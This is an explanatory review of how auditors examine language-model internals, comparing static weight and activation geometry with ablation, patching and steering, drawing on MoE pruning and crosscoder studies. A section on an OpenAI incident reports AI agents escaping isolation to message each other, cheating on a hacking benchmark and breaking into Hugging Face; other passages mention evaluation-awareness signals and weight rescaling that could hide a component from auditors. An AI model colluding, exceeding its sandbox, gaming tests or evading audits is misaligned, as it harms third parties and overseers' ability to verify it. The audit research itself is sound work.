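# When static geometry can stand in for interventional evidence in model audits

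## Static geometry, interventions and what auditors are allowed to do

In a model audit, people examine an AI model to check its developer's claims about it, or to find out whether it contains something the developer has not declared. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious version in which outsiders verify a leading company's safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to non-public information. In practice, outside evaluators can often only prompt a model and read its responses.

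An auditor with more access can examine a model's internals in two ways. The first is static geometry, which means measuring lengths, angles and groupings in the model's internal numbers without changing its computation. The second is intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal part of the model and observing how the output changes. Static geometry takes fewer resources and requires less from the developer. But a model can contain a structure it doesn't use, so an auditor who only measures may report a mechanism that has no effect on the output.

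### What there is to measure

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes from each input, and they are lost after the run unless someone records them.

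Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, which is a single vector at each token position. Attention heads add to it by carrying information from one position to another. Feed-forward units each take a weighted sum of the vector's entries, pass it through a simple non-linear function and add the result back. Because all these parts add to the same vector, researchers can compare what they write as vectors in one space.

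The simplest measurement is a norm, which is the length of a vector or the overall size of a matrix. For a vector, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²), so (3, 4) has norm 5. If the auditor also has the model from before the developer fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples), they can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The norm of this weight difference in each layer shows where fine-tuning changed the model most.

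A direction is a vector in activation or weight space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. A common way to find one is to subtract one average activation from another. For refusal, this gives d = mean(h on prompts the model refuses) − mean(h on prompts it answers), where h is the activation at some layer. Directions can also come from a probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a label or an output from activations, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a separately trained network that reconstructs activations from many features, only a few of which are active at once. The direction that an SAE feature adds to the reconstructed activation is called its decoder direction. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

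Clusters are groups of vectors that lie closer to one another than to the rest. The standard method, k-means, assigns each vector v to the group k whose centre cₖ is nearest (the smallest ‖v − cₖ‖), then recomputes the centres and repeats.

### Three ways to intervene

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write an intervention as do(h := h̃), which means replacing the activation h with h̃ and leaving the rest of the computation intact. The three common interventions differ in their choice of h̃.

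Ablation removes a component or direction by replacing its activation h with zero, h := 0, or with an average over many inputs, h := h̄. The formula h := h − (h·v)v removes a single direction v of length 1 and keeps everything else. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that averages have an advantage, because zero may never occur when the model runs normally, and the model's reaction to it may then reflect the unusual input more than the loss of the component.

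Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input, h(x) := h(x′). Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher records an activation while the model processes the same sentence about Italy, inserts it into the run about France, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Rome".

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's hidden state h while the model runs, h := h + αv. The size of α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction.

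All three require computation. Testing the attention heads one at a time in BERT, a small language model from 2018, takes 144 evaluations, one per head, and each evaluation covers a whole set of prompts. Interventions can also give misleading results, because a badly chosen replacement can produce an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works.

### The permissions behind "white-box"

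People in the field sort access into black-box (prompts in, answers out), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box (full access). The term "white-box" groups together several permissions that a developer can grant separately.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | Measure norms, directions and clusters in the weights |
| Weights and a reference model | Also compute the weight difference |
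| Recorded activations | Train probes and SAEs, find directions and clusters, on inputs that someone else may have chosen |
| Permission to run the model | Choose the inputs, and compare outputs |
| Gradients | Estimate how a very small change to any part would alter the output |
| Permission to edit | Ablate, patch, steer or fine-tune |

Access to weights and the ability to intervene are separate, so the rows do not form a ranking. A developer can offer steering through an online interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, which lets the auditor intervene without access to the weights. An auditor can also have all the weights and still be unable to intervene.

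Auditors may be limited to static measurements because the model file is unsafe to use. Some common formats for saved models can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads them, and an unusual architecture may need the supplier's own program to work. An auditor who suspects the supplier can use a minimal tool to read only the raw numbers. A developer worried about theft may also let auditors inspect weights only on an isolated machine that lacks the hardware to run a large model, or under terms that forbid changing anything. Finally, someone screening a public library of many thousands of models can compute norms on all of them, one file at a time on an ordinary processor, but could never run a full set of ablations on each. Screening here means using a measurement that takes little compute to decide what to test further, without treating it as the finding.

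The access scale that policy writers used in 2026 comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They created the levels because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. In their reading, AL1 matches the code's "best practice", AL2 its "state of the art" and AL3 its "more innovative" processes.

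Static geometry fits this scale awkwardly. Charnock and colleagues classify observing neuron activations as grey-box access, and gradients and changing the model's internal states as white-box. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data counts as grey-box even though it changes the model. Their list of methods doesn't include giving evaluators the weights.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels but separate reading the internals from writing to them, and they place full reading of the weights at AL3. An auditor with a file of weights and no permission to run it would therefore hold one item from the top level and lack most of the bottom one. (The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a different scale, which grades how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.)

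Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the auditing institute AVERI, also treats reading and writing as separate requests. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to receive intermediate activations. It also wants "steerable endpoints", interfaces through which evaluators can apply the steering that a company uses in its own tests. The post's examples, from Anthropic's work on whether its models notice that they are being tested, show the difference. Anthropic read the activations of the model Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of such awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in the model's written reasoning. This established that the signal was present. To learn whether it affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the related internal vectors in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and certain kinds of misbehaviour became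 somewhat more common.

Companies have reasons to limit outside access. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk that come with it, including model theft, tampering and leaked credentials. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have begun to measure how much each extra permission improves an audit.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

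METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, on seven questions agreed in advance. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more datasets and received them several times. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

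The plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps that earlier drafts had identified, so it would be unfair to call this stonewalling. But the arrangement falls outside the AL scale, because the investigators had far more information than AL1 provides but less access to the main model than any paying customer has to a released one.

One of the seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark itself contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. Some of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given one of these tasks. The obvious experiment would be to rerun the same model on only solvable tasks and count how often it cheats, but the team couldn't do this because they had no access to the model.

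### Why a causal claim needs an intervention

Joshi and colleagues address the general form of this difficulty with a three-step ladder borrowed from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked on the mathematics of cause and effect. The lowest step covers associations, or whether A and B go together. The middle step covers interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top step covers counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B for one particular input. Evidence from one step does not justify a claim on the step above.

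The running example is refusal. Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activation h whether a model will refuse a prompt, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal. An auditor may then say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that the layer causes refusal, the auditor has to compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), and no amount of passive recording can supply the first term because of possible confounders. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary and pass that information separately to h and to the decision to refuse. The probe would then predict refusal well, even though editing h would have no effect on it.

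Weights differ from recordings because they define the model itself, so someone who has all of them can in principle work out the result of any intervention. But doing so means running the model, on paper or on a chip. A norm or an angle is a summary that discards nearly all of what the weights determine, so the argument about recordings still applies to it.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that about half can be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Few of the papers state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure, so the annotators relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers use these verbs loosely, so the count deserves some caution. The finding is about wording, and Joshi and colleagues are careful not to call the underlying results unreliable.

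The same standard applies to interventions. If patching a component changes the output, that change was sufficient to alter the model's behavior under the test conditions, but changing other components might have the same effect. If steering along v produces refusals, someone can use v to control the model, but the model may not use v when no one is steering it. An auditor who intervenes can claim more than one who only measures, but still can't claim to have identified the mechanism.

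Neel Nanda and others offer a practical reply to all this, which is to choose a test task close to the real goal and judge a method by whether it works on that task. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants an alarm that goes off at the right time. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in deployment, and they cite probes that stopped working when the data changed.

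### The quarrel over attention weights

Language researchers had a version of this argument about attention weights in 2019. An attention layer computes a weighted average over the words of a text, and the weights are easy to display as a heat map. Many papers presented these maps as explanations of what the model had based its decision on.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. It compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the prediction when the word was deleted. On film reviews, agreement was modest, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of how far two orderings agree, from −1 to 1) of about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation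 was around 0.1. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model had attended heavily to "waste". They found a different set of weights that favoured "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random moved the output for that review by a median of 0.006.

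Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the rest. They argued that the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model, so substituting attention weights by hand, separately for each review, does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

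"Attention is not not Explanation" reports that fixing the attention weights to be equal for every word lowered the score on a news-sorting task only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model barely needed attention for that task, so the task could not settle whether attention explains predictions. On film reviews, the learned weights did carry information about which words matter. A plain network that saw each word in isolation scored 0.905 when given the original model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to predict well while attending differently.

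The two sides ultimately disagreed about which intervention counts as a fair test. Kadem and Zheng trace how the field then moved from looking at attention to removing attention heads. They recount experiments by Michel and colleagues in which most of BERT's heads contributed little, and removing the heads with the highest average attention weights did not necessarily do the most damage.

### Four things an audit can claim about an effect

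An intervention yields several facts, so asking whether the geometry predicts the intervention is too coarse. Define the effect of a component as Δ = m(after the intervention) − m(before), where m is some measure of the output, such as the share of prompts that the model refuses. An auditor may claim that an effect is present (Δ differs from zero by more than chance would produce), or may make a claim about its rank among the effects of other components, its sign, or its size.

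In an invented example, a model refuses 60% of a set of prompts. Ablating head A lowers this to 20%, ablating head B instead raises it to 70%, and ablating head C leaves it at 60%. The effects are −40, +10 and 0 percentage points, so A has the largest effect, B a smaller one and C none. The opposite signs mean that A promotes refusal and B suppresses it.

Now suppose the auditor had only the norms of the three heads' weights, and these were 9, 4 and 1. They would rank the heads perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1 (Spearman's rho, another measure of how far two orderings agree, from −1 to 1), although a random ordering of three items would do the same one time in six. The norms would not show the sign of an effect, because a norm is never negative. They also would not settle which heads have an effect, since C has a norm of 1 and no effect, and the auditor would need a separate source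 for a threshold. The rank correlation also does not test whether the norms match the sizes of the effects, since norms of 900, 4 and 1 would give the same value.

Averaging over prompts can hide opposite effects. If a head raises refusal on medical questions and lowers it by the same amount on legal ones, its average effect over a balanced set of prompts is zero, and an audit that reports "no effect" based on that average misses both.

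### The same function with different weights

Even a claim about ranking can fail for a purely mathematical reason. A ReLU unit is a feed-forward unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Give one such unit an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and it computes 3·ReLU(2x). Give another an input weight of 200 and an output weight of 0.03, and it computes 0.03·ReLU(200x). For x = 1 both produce 6. For x = −1 both produce 0. They agree everywhere, because for any positive c

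(a/c) · ReLU(c·w·x) = a · ReLU(w·x).

An auditor who ranks units by input weight puts the second a hundred times above the first, and one who ranks by output weight puts it a hundred times below. Ablation correctly shows that they contribute equally, since removing either unit at x = 1 lowers the output by 6. Recorded activations do not fix the ranking, because the units' internal values at x = 1 are 2 and 200. Steering by a fixed raw amount has the same weakness. Adding 1 to the internal value shifts the output by 3 in the first unit and by 0.03 in the second, so a claim about effect size means little unless the auditor states what the added amount was relative to.

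The same rescaling works in an attention head, where multiplying the matrix that reads information in by c and dividing the matrix that writes it out by c leaves the function unchanged. One of Kadem and Zheng's criteria for a faithful explanation is that it should not change between versions of a model that compute the same thing. A single weight norm fails this test. The product of the two ReLU weights passes because it is 6 in both units, but it still doesn't measure importance, since the unit does nothing on the inputs that matter if x is never positive there.

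Training tends to discourage lopsided pairs because developers commonly add weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and in its simplest form penalises the sum of their squares. That sum is 13 for the first unit and about 40,000 for the second. Because of this penalty, norms may track importance fairly well in an ordinary trained network. But a supplier who wanted to make a component look negligible could rescale it after training without changing the network's outputs.

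## Norms and usage statistics as measures of a component's importance

Engineers shrink large models by deleting the parts that seem to matter least, so they need a way to identify those parts without much computation. Much of the evidence on whether norms track importance comes from their work on mixture-of-experts models.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, many separate feed-forward networks (the experts) sit side by side. A small matrix, the router, scores all of them for each token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

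y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where x is the token's hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight, the router's score turned into a positive fraction. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Some models add shared experts that process every token.

This design saves computation, but the machine still has to hold every expert in memory. Pruning permanently removes some experts, usually those that rank lowest on a chosen statistic. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang et al., 2025) compared 16 such criteria. An auditor could compute two of these, the norm of an expert's own weights and the norm of its router weights, from a weight file alone. Other criteria, such as how often the router picks an expert or how large the expert's outputs are, require running the model on text. Jaiswal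 and colleagues found that criteria based on activations and gradients were better for choosing which experts to prune.

### One expert, one token

Good pruning results don't establish that a statistic identifies the experts that matter. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this directly on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They took four statistics from the pruning literature and computed each for every expert over a body of Wikipedia text:

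- utilization rate, the share of tokens that the router sends to the expert
- activation norm, the size of the expert's output
- mean routing weight, averaged over the tokens that the expert processes
- activation standard deviation, the spread of its output values

All four need recorded activations or permission to run the model. None is a weight norm.

For each statistic and layer, Engmann and colleagues sampled 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the output of the highest-ranked one, and recorded the change in loss, ΔL(high). They did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert to get ΔL(low). The loss is −log p(correct next token), so an ablation that halves that probability raises the loss by about 0.69. If the statistic tracks importance, D = ΔL(high) − ΔL(low) should be positive on average.

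They reported the result as Cohen's d, the mean of D divided by its standard deviation. If D were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more harm at about 58% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics at five layers in three models, for a total of 60 combinations. To count as an effect, a combination had to pass both a t-test at p < 0.0025, corrected for 20 tests per model, and a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme positions. None passed both. The largest effect, d = 0.222, came from activation standard deviation at Qwen's last layer. It passed the t-test (p = 0.002) but not the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.036), so they classed it as noise. The effect for activation norm, often the strongest criterion in pruning comparisons, never exceeded d = 0.157.

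A null result could mean that 200 positions were too few. As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the test using each expert's routing weight at the tested token instead of its average over the text. At OLMoE's last layer this gave d = 0.231, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.37 and p = 0.0013. There was no reliable effect at OLMoE's other layers or in the other two models, where d was at most 0.124. Even at OLMoE's last layer, the ratio of the two routing weights only weakly predicted the size of the difference in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.20.

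The contrast between the control and the four statistics is less clear than Engmann and colleagues suggest. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so the rule that excluded the Qwen result would also have excluded the control. The two effects are also almost the same size. The signs are mixed overall, but activation norm has a positive d in 14 of its 15 combinations, averaging about 0.06. Results from the same model aren't fully independent, but this looks more like a weak real effect than no effect.

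Engmann and colleagues don't rule out small positive effects. Their intervals extend about 0.14 either side of each estimate, and they claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect. An effect of 0.06 would still be of little use to an auditor, because the higher-ranked expert would be the more important one barely more often than chance.

### Redundancy flatters a bad proxy

When removing nearly any expert does little harm, pruning by these statistics will seem to work even if their ranking is useless. Engmann and colleagues investigated this by removing more experts at a time. In OLMoE, they ablated the active experts with the highest routing weights, from one up to seven of the eight, at 500 positions per layer. At the five layers they tested in the first ten, removing seven raised the mean loss by at most 0.083, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%.

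In the last layer, by contrast, the mean loss rose by 0.155 after two removals and by 0.431 after seven. The median rise was still below 0.02, so removing the seven experts had little effect at a typical position. The damage was concentrated in a minority of positions. At the worst 5%, the loss rose by at least 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 14 or more.

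The size of an expert's contribution does not seem enough to explain why the last layer is special. The layer adds up its experts' weighted outputs, so zeroing expert i shifts the layer's output by exactly gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. From the first layer to the last, the average shift grew 41-fold in OLMoE and about 38-fold in Qwen, but the control found no reliable effect at Qwen's last layer.

In Qwen, Engmann and colleagues found that experts with higher routing weights produced larger shifts, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. The size of the shift correlated much more weakly with the effect on the model's output scores, at 0.28 to 0.39 from layer 6 onwards and 0.08 at the first layer. The norm of a contribution measures how much it adds to the residual stream, but later layers may make little use of what it adds.

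### What happens when half the experts go

Deployed pruning deletes a quarter or half of the experts in every layer, for every token. This is a much harsher intervention than removing one expert at one token, and it leads to different conclusions about these statistics.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived a criterion from the error that pruning causes. Suppose the router would have sent a token to expert j, which is now gone. It promotes another expert i in its place, with a routing weight g′ᵢ no larger than gⱼ. The main part of the resulting error is

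‖gⱼEⱼ − g′ᵢEᵢ‖ ≤ gⱼ(‖Eⱼ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖).

Nobody knows in advance which expert will step in, but deleting experts with a small gⱼ‖Eⱼ‖ helps to keep the bound low. The REAP score is therefore the average of gⱼ(x)‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that the router sends to expert j. This is the shift from the previous experiment, averaged over text. Lasby and colleagues compared it with usage frequency and activation norm, and measured how well the pruned models wrote code:

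| Model and share of experts removed | Usage frequency | Activation norm | REAP | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 25% | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-30B, 50% | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.558 |
| Kimi-K2, 25% | 0.284 | 0.579 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Kimi-K2, 50% | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 | 0.631 |

In Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, usage frequency is clearly worse than some other measures of importance. The top row alone would suggest that it is as good as any.

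The choice of selection criterion matters under heavy pruning, although Engmann and colleagues argue that redundancy makes most criteria interchangeable. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) includes random deletion as a baseline. With half its experts deleted at random, Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. It solved 66% when the experts were selected by usage frequency and 95% when they were selected by REAP, close to the intact model's 96%. With three quarters deleted, the scores were 0%, 1% and 76%, respectively. These differences appeared even though the model is highly redundant by Engmann and colleagues' measure, since each token uses only 8 of its 128 experts.

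The two sets of results are compatible because they test different claims. After a single ablation, the rest of the network is intact and can compensate for the error, whereas pruning every layer lets errors build up. An average over many texts may also predict a component's average effect while predicting almost nothing about its effect on a given token. So the token-level audit is still evidence about tokens, but its explanation of why pruning succeeds applies only to light pruning.

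All three models in that audit are highly redundant, and Engmann and colleagues leave open whether the statistics work better in models with fewer experts. Mixtral, which has 8 experts per layer and uses 2, offers some evidence. Jaiswal and colleagues found that deleting certain single experts from it abruptly reduced its performance, while deleting others had almost no effect. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed a quarter of its experts, its score on school mathematics fell from 48% to 24% if they chose the experts with REAP, 20% if they chose at random and 9% if they chose by usage frequency. Usage frequency therefore did worse than random choice even in this less redundant model.

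One weakness of REAP is that its scores depend on the text used to compute them. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated their compression methods on general web text instead of code, coding performance collapsed, in several cases to zero. An auditor who measures norms on harmless prompts could similarly overlook an expert that matters only for dangerous ones.

Separate scores for each expert, such as norms, also fail to reflect that an expert's importance depends partly on the rest of the set. If two experts do the same job, both score highly, although the model may need only one. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead searched for the set of experts that together best reproduced the layer's original output. When one version of this method kept a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts, the model solved 88% of MATH-500, 12 percentage points more than with REAP.

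### An attention head with a large output matrix

An auditor who can intervene may still need norms to choose a fair comparison. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took a single layer of Gemma 4 31B, which Google trained on text, and used it unchanged in an agent for a simulated robot task with cubes. One of the layer's 32 attention heads had already stood out for attending strongly to earlier copies of the current word in English sentences. Bektursun wanted to know whether the robot agent depended on that head too.

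The intact agent succeeded in 19 of 30 episodes. Zeroing the chosen head cut this to 3, and zeroing a comparison head from the same layer cut it to 14. The losses were 53.3 and 16.7 percentage points, a ratio of 3.2. When Bektursun retrained the agent with five random seeds, zeroing the chosen head did more damage every time, but the average ratio fell to 1.8.

The comparison head had a low word-copying score, but it may have differed from the chosen head in other ways. Bektursun picked new comparison heads that resembled the chosen one in a simpler property. The ratio was 2.8 against three heads with a similar activation norm. It was only 1.2 against the three with the most similar output-projection norm (the size of the matrix through which a head writes to the residual stream), so most of the chosen head's apparent special role disappeared in that comparison.

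The same data don't support the conclusion that a head's output-projection norm makes it important. In a regression over all 32 heads that combined this norm with three other properties, the norm had no detectable effect (p = 0.75), and all four together explained only 15% of the variation in damage. The matched comparison rests on three heads. Zeroing two of them caused drops of 60 and 57 points, and the reported average implies a drop of about 20 for the third. Across the layer, zeroing heads with higher word-copying scores did somewhat less damage, the reverse of what the original idea would suggest.

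The weight norm was useful here as a control, though it did not predict the ranking of the heads. It can be computed from the weights alone, and matching on it showed that a comparison had made one head look more exceptional than it was.

### Features that looked new after chat training

Auditors also use norms to ask what fine-tuning added to a model. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature j a single strength fⱼ(x), but two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reasoned that a feature with no direction in the base model must be new in the chat model. Their statistic compares the two norms:

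Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The score is 0.5 when a feature's norms in the two models are equal, and 1 when its base norm is zero. A feature with a norm of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.95, above the usual "chat-only" cutoff of 0.9. The auditor needs both models' activations and enough computing power to train the crosscoder.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the training method can produce this pattern for concepts that the base model already had. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the loss for each feature. If a concept plays only a small part in the base model, keeping a base direction for it can increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. Training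 then shrinks the direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

They call the other artefact latent decoupling. If a concept is active at strength α in both models, with a direction of norm 1 in each, one shared feature incurs a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. Two separate features, one for each model, incur a penalty of α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), also 2α. Both versions rebuild the activations equally well, so the training objective doesn't favour the shared one, and the split version makes a concept that both models share look new.

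To detect false labels, Minder and colleagues scaled each supposedly new feature by the factor β that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the feature is present only in the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and 2,132 of them (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. Across five pairs of models, including some with medical or reasoning fine-tuning, the share of false labels ranged from 50% to 98%.

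A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It allows only a fixed number of active features per batch instead of penalising norms, so splitting one concept into two features wastes one of the available slots. On Gemma 2 2B, it labelled just 134 features as chat-only, and one of those labels was false.

Minder and colleagues then tested the features causally. They took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If those features capture what chat training changed, the predictions should move closer to the chat model's own. They measured the remaining gap as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

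For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of the response, where the two models differ most, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between them and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. So the same norm formula predicted which half had the larger effect under only one of the two training methods.

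The L1 crosscoder did contain useful features. When Minder and colleagues ranked them by the two parts of their ratio test instead of by norm, the top half had nearly as large an effect as the best BatchTopK features. The ratio test is also static, since it only fits numbers to recorded activations, so the failure was specific to the norm.

The experiment used the middle layers of small models and compared large groups, so it doesn't show that Δ can rank individual features. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

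Later work has found other problems with the labels. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder almost never gives a norm of exactly zero, so the number of "new" features depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The paper addresses this by reserving some features for each model and forcing the other model's direction to zero for those features. Because the designer imposes these zeros, they are not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

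Norms can also lead to a feature being labelled as shared when it isn't. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many features that were labelled as shared based on their norms, although their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. But models with different architectures needn't use the same coordinates, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that those labels were wrong.

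### What a norm can support

The rescaling described earlier makes the weight norms of experts and attention heads unreliable, and the router's norms are unreliable too. Adding the same vector to every expert's router weights changes their norms but shifts all the scores for a token equally, so the choice of experts and the routing weights stay the same. An auditor who has only a weight file from a supplier with a motive to conceal something therefore can't rank components by norm. The exception is a component whose output matrix is exactly zero, since it adds nothing on any input.

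The norm of a component's output, such as gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, is unchanged by this rescaling. It measures how far removing the component would move the residual stream on the inputs measured, but not how later layers would respond. A statistic that is unchanged by the rescaling can still be unreliable. Multiplying a feature's strength by some number and dividing both its directions by the same number leaves the crosscoder's Δ unchanged, yet the labels based on Δ were wrong for thousands of features.

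An auditor who has recorded activations from relevant prompts can reasonably use output norms to decide which components to ablate first and to choose comparison components with similar norms. To claim that the ranking reflects importance, the auditor also needs to compare removing components by rank with removing them at random, and to remove enough that random removal visibly damages the model.

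## Clusters in weights and hidden states, tested by removal and patching

Norms and usage statistics score components one at a time, so they can miss groups of components that work together. An auditor can look for such groups by clustering a model's neurons by the weights that connect them. They can also cluster its hidden states (the vectors recorded at a token) to see which inputs the model represents alike. Researchers have tested both kinds of cluster by removing or altering them.

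### Cutting a network at its weakest connections

In an early test, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan and colleagues (2020) trained plain feed-forward networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each to recognise images of handwritten digits, clothing or everyday objects, and pruned 90% of the weights. They then treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and used each weight's absolute value as the strength of its edge.

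A good division of this graph has strong lines inside the groups and weak lines between them. Filan and colleagues measured this with the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ), summed over the k groups,

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all the lines at each of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by k gives a probability. Pick a group at random and follow one of its lines, favouring strong lines in proportion to their strength. The result is the chance that the line leads out of the group.

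Checking every possible division would take far too long, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of line strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total line strength. The algorithm computes L = D⁻¹(D − A) and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.) Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm then uses each neuron's k numbers as coordinates and groups the neurons with k-means. An auditor needs only the weight file to do this.

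Filan and colleagues tested whether training had produced more structure than chance by shuffling the weights within each layer 320 times and clustering every shuffled network into four groups. All ten clothing networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, as did seven of the ten digit networks but only one of the ten object networks. Among networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, the counts were ten for clothing, ten for digits and nine for objects. The divisions were still weak. In the clothing networks trained with dropout, the chance of leaving a group was about 43%, compared with 50% after shuffling.

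The rescaling described earlier also affects these clusters, so a supplier could use it to rearrange them. A factor of 100 makes a neuron's incoming connections 10,000 times stronger relative to its outgoing ones, so the neuron will tend to join the cluster that feeds it.

### What removing the groups did

For the removal test, Filan and colleagues took one network trained with dropout on clothing images, divided it into ten clusters and split each cluster by layer, which gave 24 groups. They zeroed the incoming weights of each group in turn and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from zeroing 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They counted a group as important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons, and if zeroing its weights reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than zeroing any of the random groups did.

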